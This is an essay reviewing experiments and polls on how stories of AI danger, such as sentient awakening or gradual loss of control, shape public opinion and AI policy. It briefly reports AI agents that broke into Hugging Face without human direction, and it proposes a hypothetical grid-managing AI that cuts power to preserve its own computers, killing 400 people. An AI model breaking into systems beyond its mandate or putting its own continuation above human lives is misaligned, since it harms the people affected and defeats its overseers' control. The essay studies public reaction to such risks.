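Someone who pictures AI danger as a machine waking up might want different laws from someone who pictures people slowly handing over their decisions to machines. Campaigners and their critics often assume that these pictures shape public opinion. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups different texts, then asking everyone the same questions.

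Most experiments have measured fear or concern, and only some have measured support for policy. In those, making AI sound more human or more menacing hardly changed which laws people wanted. Explaining what could go wrong and what a government could do about it had a clearer effect.

### A fictional assistant named Corion

The experiments that come closest to testing the awakening story separate an AI's sentience from its autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 2,702 American adults. Three of the four researchers work at the Sentience Institute, which also conducts the long-running survey on sentient AI.

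Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze blows through the room, and Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. The comparison groups read about a Corion that can't do or feel such things. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

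The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth combined them, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants rated several statements about AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were about harm, for example that AI may be harmful to future generations, and three were about banning advanced kinds of AI.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
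|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Up (0.28) | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | Up (0.32) | Up (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Up (0.24) | No clear effect | No clear effect | Down (0.15) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Up (0.11) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The numbers in brackets are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For experiments 3 and 4, they are converted from the published test statistics. In experiment 2, *d* was 0.30, which meant that readers of the sentient version scored about 0.6 of a point higher on the seven-point scale of support for bans. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the sentient version would be the stronger supporter of bans about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were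 no effect.

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect shrank each time, and it never raised support for bans. Sentience raised support for bans in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and had no measurable effect in experiment 4. If sentience made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in experiment 3 about 4 times in 100 (p = .037), and at least as large as the one in experiment 4 about 87 times in 100 (p = .869).

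The three results for sentience, weighted by number of participants, average almost exactly zero. Based on Experiment 4 alone, neither description is likely to raise or lower support for bans by more than about 0.11.

### Why the results for sentience changed

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that participants in experiment 2 inferred Corion's autonomy from its sentience. Nobody had told them whether Corion could act independently, but those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. In an earlier pilot study, people asked to rank the capacities that make up sentience had included free will and self-awareness along with emotions. If this explanation is right, a machine with feelings frightens people because they assume it also has a will. In experiments 3 and 4, the text specified whether the AI was autonomous, and sentience no longer made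 AI seem more harmful.

This fits the awakening story, in which Skynet gets its mind and its will at the same instant, but it doesn't explain why sentience lowered support for bans in experiment 3. Pauketat and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed. The text also used labels, such as calling Corion "sentient" but not "autonomous", which may have clashed with what readers understood by the words. When experiment 4 removed the labels, the fall in support disappeared, but the rise from experiment 2 didn't come back. Both earlier effects were weak, and experiment 4 had a much larger sample, so they could also be due to chance.

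Autonomy made AI seem more harmful without detectably increasing support for banning it, even though people who saw more harm also tended to support bans in every experiment, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. A small rise in perceived harm would lead to an even smaller rise in support. In experiment 4, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11. Even if the whole correlation of 0.58 came from perceived harm causing support for bans, support would have risen by only about 0.06, which was too little to detect with 1,451 people. Perceived harm may well affect policy views, but people saw only slightly more harm in an assistant that stopped work to read about the wind.

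The questions about bans also matched the story poorly. One was about banning AI-enhanced humans, which Corion is not. Another was about banning the development of sentience in AI, which a reader might support out of sympathy for Corion rather than fear of it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a similar question and traced the idea partly to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a moratorium on research that might create artificial experience. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their analysis without the sentience question and got consistent results, so that question can't explain the pattern by itself.

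A more serious limitation is that people can become more worried about AI without wanting to ban anything. They might prefer compulsory testing, licences or the right to sue a company whose system causes harm. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI down separately from support for bans, which helps a little. But their questions on slowing down covered public campaigns and government regulation in general, so we still can't tell from the answers whether a description of AI makes people favour one kind of law over another.

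### Killer robots and film reminders

Opponents of weapons that choose their own targets have long called them "killer robots", and critics have accused them of frightening the public with science fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested the accusation in a YouGov poll and reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half read a question in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Their answers were almost the same, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. Most people also supported a campaign for a ban, whether its name mentioned "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons".

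Carpenter and Kevin Young later also studied films in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for the political science website Good Authority. Their sample was a representative group of 1,000 Americans, probably the same people as in the earlier test, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence. Participants marked which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half did this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had the films fresh in their minds when they gave their opinion.

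Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion overall. However, heavy viewers of science fiction opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first.

The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else is weak evidence that films change people's opinions, since people who already distrust intelligent machines may enjoy watching them go wrong. The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the order of the questions. But heavy viewers were a small part of the sample, and a result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be due to chance.

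A list of titles is also a much weaker reminder than a news article that compares a real break-in with *Terminator 2*. Opposition was already so high that even a stronger reminder might not have raised it much. If the finding applies to news about AI, the film references in the "Skynet Day" article will have most affected readers who already knew the films well.

### Whether human-like words matter

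Readers are less likely to notice a verb such as "decided", which several journalists used of OpenAI's agents, than a reference to Skynet. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this subtler framing with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about large language models or recommendation systems, the software that picks videos and products for people, and wrote two versions of each. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

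Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of this material. Hou and colleagues compared how much the two groups' answers changed on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace workers, and whether humans might lose control of AI.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect an effect. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the results are three times as likely if the wording makes no difference as under the rival hypothesis. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive. Fear of losing control was among the 12, though its result for language models alone was unclear.

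A separate group of 97 people read unedited warnings about catastrophe, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their answers about loss of control were inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their comparison somewhat favors substance, because the warnings had no matching control text and the researchers measured their effect only against the same readers' earlier answers. The questions about testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, so some of the change may have come from the questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, because both groups answered the same sets of questions.

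These results make it hard to argue that one article saying an AI "decided" something would change a reader's opinion of AI, but they don't show what years of such articles might do. The texts were neutral explanations, and none described an AI that had "gone rogue". Hou and colleagues asked about risks and responsibility, not about laws.

### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

If the idea of a conscious machine adds to people's fear, denying that AI is conscious should reduce that fear. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the American research organisation FrameWorks Institute, advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. The advice comes from research between 2022 and 2024.

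In focus groups and interviews, some people at first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants people to think about biased data and discrimination instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns".

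The reassurance is understandable, since most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous. But advocates who follow the advice might make people less worried about a danger that doesn't depend on consciousness, as the coffee robot illustrates. FrameWorks Institute worries about another side effect, that people who think of AI as unfeeling data processing may also think it is objective and free of error.

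The evidence for the calming effect is also fairly weak. The focus groups had 36 participants in all, and people in a group influence one another. The participants also saw the sentence about consciousness together with a technical definition, and the definition may have caused much of the effect.

The FrameWorks Institute's surveys contain a cleaner comparison. In the first of three waves, 1,557 Americans read either one of six short messages or nothing. Two of the messages were identical except that one ended by denying that AI has "awareness or consciousness like humans do". Everyone then rated eight policies, such as strict limits on the data that companies may use and a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

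Comparing the readers of those two messages would show whether denying consciousness makes people more or less willing to regulate AI. FrameWorks Institute instead compared each message with the group that read nothing. It lists a better understanding of AI and a greater sense of control as benefits of the sentence about consciousness, but not more support for any law. The seven groups had about 220 people each, so a direct comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.27 or more, which is close to the largest effect of sentience on support for bans in the Corion experiments.

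### What warnings about catastrophe do

The clearest effect on support for policy comes from an experiment with 1,200 Americans by an Oxford master's student. One group read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, one read a hopeful article about ways to prevent it, one read a mixture of the two, and a control group read none of them. All three articles covered both deliberate misuse and AI getting out of control.

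The frightening article raised people's estimate of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9 per cent rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI compared with the control group. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, although the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. People who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, but so were people who expected regulation to work, and the hopeful article did more to persuade readers that it would.

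A frightening story could therefore increase support for stopping AI without being the best way to win support for governing it. The student cautioned that the study had tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so other differences between the articles might have caused the results.

Headlines alone can make people think a catastrophe is more likely. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate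 risks or its benefits.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, their readers expected immediate harms to have somewhat less impact, but this effect fell just short of significance after correcting for multiple tests, and a larger experiment did not replicate it. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

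Hoes and Gilardi also invited participants in their first experiment to sign a petition for responsible AI, and asked those in the second about their support for AI policies. Their article reports only participants' views on how capable AI is of causing each harm, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. It shows that headlines about AI doom can raise fear of it without reducing other worries, but it doesn't show that they increase support for AI policies.

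*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that existential risk was the least compelling of six themes for messages about AI. Jobs did best, followed by children. The other themes were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a total of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI.

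This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them changes opinion. If one message raised support for a law from 50 to 55 per cent and every other message raised it to 60, the first would rank last even though it works. The finding is therefore compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, which come from comparing people who had read about existential risk with people who had read nothing.

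With only three messages per theme, one weak message could also lower the theme's average. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A compelling message doesn't always lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

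Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why existential messages are weak. People may avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, or be unable to relate an AI takeover to their own lives. The researchers also suspect that films such as *The Terminator* make the danger seem like something from a superhero story. If so, the awakening story would lead people to dismiss the danger rather than panic. The message test couldn't distinguish among these explanations, because it didn't vary how a catastrophe begins or whether the AI resembles one in a film.

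Longer and more personal presentations can shift opinion further, at least for a while. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming companies could proceed largely unhindered, rose from about 50 per cent before the event to about 70 per cent afterwards. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

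Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped to write up the survey. There was no control group, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree. The only policy-related question was whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 93 per cent already agreed when they arrived. His case for the danger doesn't depend on AI being conscious, so the rise, if it was real, didn't depend on the idea of AI waking up. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a larger test in which 1,794 people in three countries each read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story increased its readers' concern.

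### An experiment on sudden and gradual onset

A search of recent preprints found no experiment that compares a sudden onset with a gradual one while keeping the harm the same. The difference between the awakening story and a slow loss of control may therefore be the least tested part of the comparison. Corion has feelings or goals from the first line, and the warnings about catastrophe each combine speed, cause and amount of harm differently.

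A suitable experiment would cross onset with consciousness. Every participant would read about the same disaster. An AI that manages a regional power grid cuts off the supply for nine days to keep electricity for its own computers, and 400 people die before engineers regain control. Only the history of the AI would differ:

| | The AI is conscious | The AI is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden onset** | Its abilities leap overnight, and it begins to have feelings the same night | Its abilities leap overnight, and it never has feelings |
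| **Gradual onset** | Its abilities reach the same level over two years, and its feelings develop along with them | Its abilities reach the same level over two years, and it never has feelings |

The top left version is the awakening story, and the bottom right is closer to what researchers mean by gradual takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that human-level AI could arrive soon even if takeoff is gradual. The disaster should therefore happen on the same date in all four versions, or readers might react to how near it is instead of how suddenly it comes. The number of households that depend on the AI should also stay the same, because how widely people use a system is separate from how fast it improves.

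All four versions would have to describe the AI's autonomy in the same words. Otherwise, readers of the conscious versions would probably imagine a more independent machine, as they did with Corion. The company's precautions would also have to be the same in every version, since Dreksler and colleagues found that safeguards strongly affected people's support for an AI project, even when people were asked to imagine that the AI had experiences. The experiment should use several disaster scenarios, perhaps one in a hospital and one in a bank, so that the result doesn't depend on a single text.

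A gradual onset gives people time to notice, so readers may blame the company or the government for ignoring the signs. The researchers can't remove this difference between the sudden and gradual versions, because warning is part of what makes an onset gradual. The best they could do is ask readers whom they blame and check how far the answers explain their views on policy.

Researchers should also ask participants how fast the change seemed. If people underestimate exponential growth, the "gradual" version may seem sudden to them even if it describes steady doubling.

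The policy questions should cover bans, pauses, tests before release, compulsory incident reporting, liability and off switches, with a separate score for each, because an average could hide opposite effects. Readers of the sudden version might favour a ban but see little point in monitoring, because in that version there is nothing to detect until the very end. Readers of the gradual version might prefer monitoring, or might decide that there is plenty of time and support none of the policies.

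Such an experiment would have to be large. For a policy that half the public supports, an effect of 0.1 would mean about four percentage points more support, enough to matter in a close vote. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of significance. The crossed design splits participants evenly between a sudden and a gradual onset, and splits the same people evenly by consciousness, so 3,140 people would be enough to test each factor separately.

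Testing the combination is much harder because researchers would have to find out whether consciousness makes more difference after a sudden onset than after a gradual one. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between those two effects would take about 12,560 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

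## What polls showed before and after the July 2026 incident

Pollsters asked Americans about AI in the months before the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and again in September. Their results are a rough test of whether the incident, the news event most often compared to Skynet, changed opinion. The test is rough because nobody could randomly assign people to hear or not hear about the break-in.

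### Questions asked on both sides of July

The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, which asks whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, reported that 55 per cent expected more harm. In a second release with the same main title, on 30 September, Quinnipiac reported 53 per cent and called the result little changed.

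| Quinnipiac question | April 2025 | 19–23 March 2026 (1,397 adults) | 24–27 September 2026 (1,202 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | Not reported | 65% | 72% |

The 2026 polls have margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between them is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points. Since the share expecting more harm fell by 2 points, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The incident could have had a small effect that Quinnipiac missed, but a rise as big as the one between April 2025 and March 2026 would almost certainly have shown up.

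Opposition to data centres rose by more than chance would easily explain, but probably for reasons that have little to do with runaway agents. In March, Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg article, also attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices.

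Gallup found a similar worsening in views of AI, but its yearly results don't show whether the change came before or after July. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's because it also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent did.

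Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the figures for February, and YouGov (2026) gives those for May and early June. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

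| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | Not reported | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The "too fast" column is almost flat, apart from the YouGov poll in early May, which used slightly different wording. But different organisations ran these polls and asked different questions. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, which would make the September figure look like a fall of 11 points. That fall probably isn't real either, because people with no firm view may well pick "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure".

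YouGov did find rising concern. Its article on a poll of 18–21 September is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which describes a much less settled public than Quinnipiac's figures do. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of public warnings about the technology, reported a similar rise in Britain. Both articles appeared about two months after the break-in and close to those warnings, so the warnings are at least as plausible an explanation for the rise as the break-in.

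### A growing gap between the parties

A national average can stay steady while groups within it move in opposite directions. At the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The gap between the parties was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second.

Some of that difference may come from the change of pollster, but answers to a question that YouGov has repeated for years have shifted in the same direction. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has since risen from 42 to 61 per cent, while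 the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

The rise among liberals can't all be due to the July 2026 incident, because YouGov had already found in 2025 that concern about extinction was growing. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have given Republicans a reason to worry less, or at least to say they were less worried. If the incident alarmed Democrats while the president reassured Republicans, the average would hardly move even though many people had been affected. The published figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a partisan gap that had been widening for years.

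Democrats and Republicans still agree on keeping AI under human control. Labow reports that similar shares of each party want the government to make this a high priority, and about eight in ten adults overall called it extremely or very important. The parties differ more over how fast companies should develop AI and over competition with other countries.

### What people are afraid of

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a YouGov poll a few months earlier, 22 per cent agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. The polls asked different questions, so the two figures don't show that fear of extinction more than tripled over the summer.

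Most of that gap comes from the wording. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) report two more polls, which fall in between.

| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | They agree that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence | 22% |
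| 29 May–3 June | The Argument, a magazine | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
| 13–15 September | Public First, for Politico | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could reasonably disagree with Yudkowsky, call extinction unlikely, and still be very concerned. The four results could therefore differ even if the public's views hadn't changed between May and September. The two lowest figures come from before the incident and the two highest from after it, so readers could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the news.

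Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents, two months after the most widely reported case of agents attacking a company without anyone directing them. The March release has no figure for this question or the one about survival, so Quinnipiac's polls don't show whether the share more concerned about agents had risen.

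More than 33 per cent of Americans may fear autonomous AI, because a person who is extremely worried about human misuse and almost as worried about agents counts only towards the 52 per cent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports answers to separate questions. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although this was not their most common worry.

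Films come up when people explain their views on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article about the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who mentioned the robots in *Terminator* and said that people relate to them. But he worried most about losing his job, and could picture a line of self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He is only one driver, but in the same poll about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

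None of these polls asked whether people thought an AI had become conscious. The Sentience Institute's November survey did, and the share who believed that some AI was already sentient was about the same as in 2021. If "Skynet Day" convinced people that AI had become conscious, the effect had disappeared by then or was too small for the survey to detect.

About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Klonick's complaint that frightening stories advertise the product is therefore a minority view, though a fairly common one.

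### Support for rules and for slowing down

In September, Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. When respondents had to choose, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports.

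People were much more divided over whether to stop AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for its pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, however, 48 per cent said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

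The Politico question had no option for slowing down. Many people who would rather slow AI down will probably choose a pause when the alternative is carrying on as before. Campaigners who cite the 48 per cent as support for a halt are therefore counting some people who would prefer a slowdown, and opponents who cite the 30 per cent are leaving out people who would accept a pause.

Large majorities held similar views long before July. A memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll from August 2023 in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement. In March 2026, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll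 in which voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion, but pollsters with no such aim got similar results.

When support is this high, even a dramatic event can't raise it much. If 80 per cent of people already favour a policy and the news wins over a quarter of the rest, support rises by only 5 points, a change that two polls of ordinary size could easily miss.

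### Why the incident's effect can't be separated out

The polls can't isolate the incident's effect because too much else happened between the spring and the autumn. OpenAI published its much fuller account of the agents in August. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. Other security breaches followed the one at Hugging Face, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Any of these could have changed opinion or cancelled out an effect of the incident, so the flat Quinnipiac result doesn't prove that the incident had no effect.

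Quinnipiac finished interviewing two days before Trump announced, on 29 September, that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures, so the announcement could not have affected the poll's results.

A comparison of the March and September polls would also not show a wave of alarm in late July if it had faded by the last week of September. Because Quinnipiac interviewed a new sample of people each time, its figures can show a change in the total but not who changed their mind or how many people moved each way.

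The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys with the same core questions, but interviews for the second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so the surveys cannot show how people reacted to the admission. Pew Research Center (2026) could make a better comparison, because it questioned 3,488 members of its standing panel about AI from 22 to 28 June. If Pew put the same questions to the same people again, it could see which of them had changed their answers, and whether those who had followed the news about Hugging Face had changed more than the others. Even then, the news might not be the cause, since people who follow such news may differ in other ways from those who don't.

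Respondents can also agree with a pollster's statement without giving anything up. YouGov's survey at the end of May included five statements about AI, some favourable and some critical, and majorities agreed with four of them. The same people can want conflicting things. In September, 69 per cent told Quinnipiac that staying ahead of China in AI was important, and Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. Quinnipiac's question about standards does mention a trade-off, slower AI development, but many respondents might welcome that. A question that mentioned a drawback for respondents themselves, such as higher prices or a delayed medical treatment, would be a harder test of their support.

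### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Jain's figures, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters shortly before the incident, show that even a fear of human extinction can have little effect on people's political priorities. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Only about 2 per cent did both, so most of the voters who gave AI priority must have had other reasons.

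The incident doesn't seem to have changed this much. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported for Semafor on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation started by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, so its sponsor had reason to hope for a higher ranking. Half of the voters polled said AI was moving too fast.

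Bloomberg nevertheless called AI a key issue in the midterms, mainly because of data centres and fears about jobs. Both descriptions could be right, since a proposed data centre can decide a local race even if most voters elsewhere care more about other things.

Voters who do put AI first may also struggle to decide whom to vote for. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Theusch, the truck driver, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

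## How the two pictures of danger enter campaigns, laws and safety rules

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI kept under human control, but anyone drafting a law to do that has to define which machines it covers. It might cover machines that have feelings, act without orders, are good at dangerous tasks, or improve themselves. Politicians and campaigners have often used the awakening story to win attention, but they mostly leave consciousness out of the rules they write.

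### The campaign against killer robots

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, and the following April a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Charli Carpenter, whose poll found that the phrase "killer robots" hardly affected public opinion, also studied the campaigners. Scholars had often asserted that popular culture influences world politics but had rarely observed it happening, so she interviewed leading advocates and attended campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

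Campaigners used films to present the issue. Carpenter's references include two 2014 posts by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Journalists also used films, as in the Wall Street Journal blog headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". These titles show how people presented the issue, but they are poor evidence of where their concern came from. Wareham had earlier worked on the campaign against landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim.

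Military officers borrowed from the films too. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He said that robots that could decide whether to harm an enemy already existed in crude form, and that the United States had to think through the implications because its rivals might build them. The next year he told senators that he didn't think it was reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. His concerns were autonomy and an arms race, and they would apply even if no weapon ever became conscious.

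The films can also help opponents of regulation. In *Terminator 2* the reprogrammed robot protects a boy, obeys his orders and shoots so precisely that it disables people without killing them. The political scientists Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode compared this "machine guardian" with American submissions to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2022. Officials had similarly described such weapons as protective, obedient and superhumanly accurate. Watts and Bode concluded that people can use the films' stories to support regulation or to oppose it. But the resemblance doesn't show that the film influenced the officials, because military leaders would want accurate, obedient weapons anyway.

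The Pentagon's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A machine could meet that definition without being very intelligent, and being conscious would not qualify a machine that waited for orders.

### Two films at Camp David

According to two popular accounts, films influenced American presidents' decisions about computers. The better-documented one concerns *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war because the machine treats a game as real. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports that Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September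 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

Kaplan names the people involved, the question and the order that followed, so the film probably put the subject on the president's agenda. But specialists were already worried. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967, and in the summer of 1983 teenagers from Milwaukee made headlines by breaking into real computers. Reagan might have signed something similar a year or two later without the film. Congress also cited the film in a 1984 committee report on computer crime, which called its picture of automatic dialling realistic. Both Reagan and Congress were responding to the part of the film in which a person breaks into a computer, and no comparable rule came from the part in which the computer tries to launch missiles.

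The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. In October 2023 his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a sentient AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he would have seen plenty more to worry about. Reed's remark implies that Biden was already concerned, and Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. The executive order he signed in October required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not anyone thought the models were sentient. Reed didn't name any provision that came from the film.

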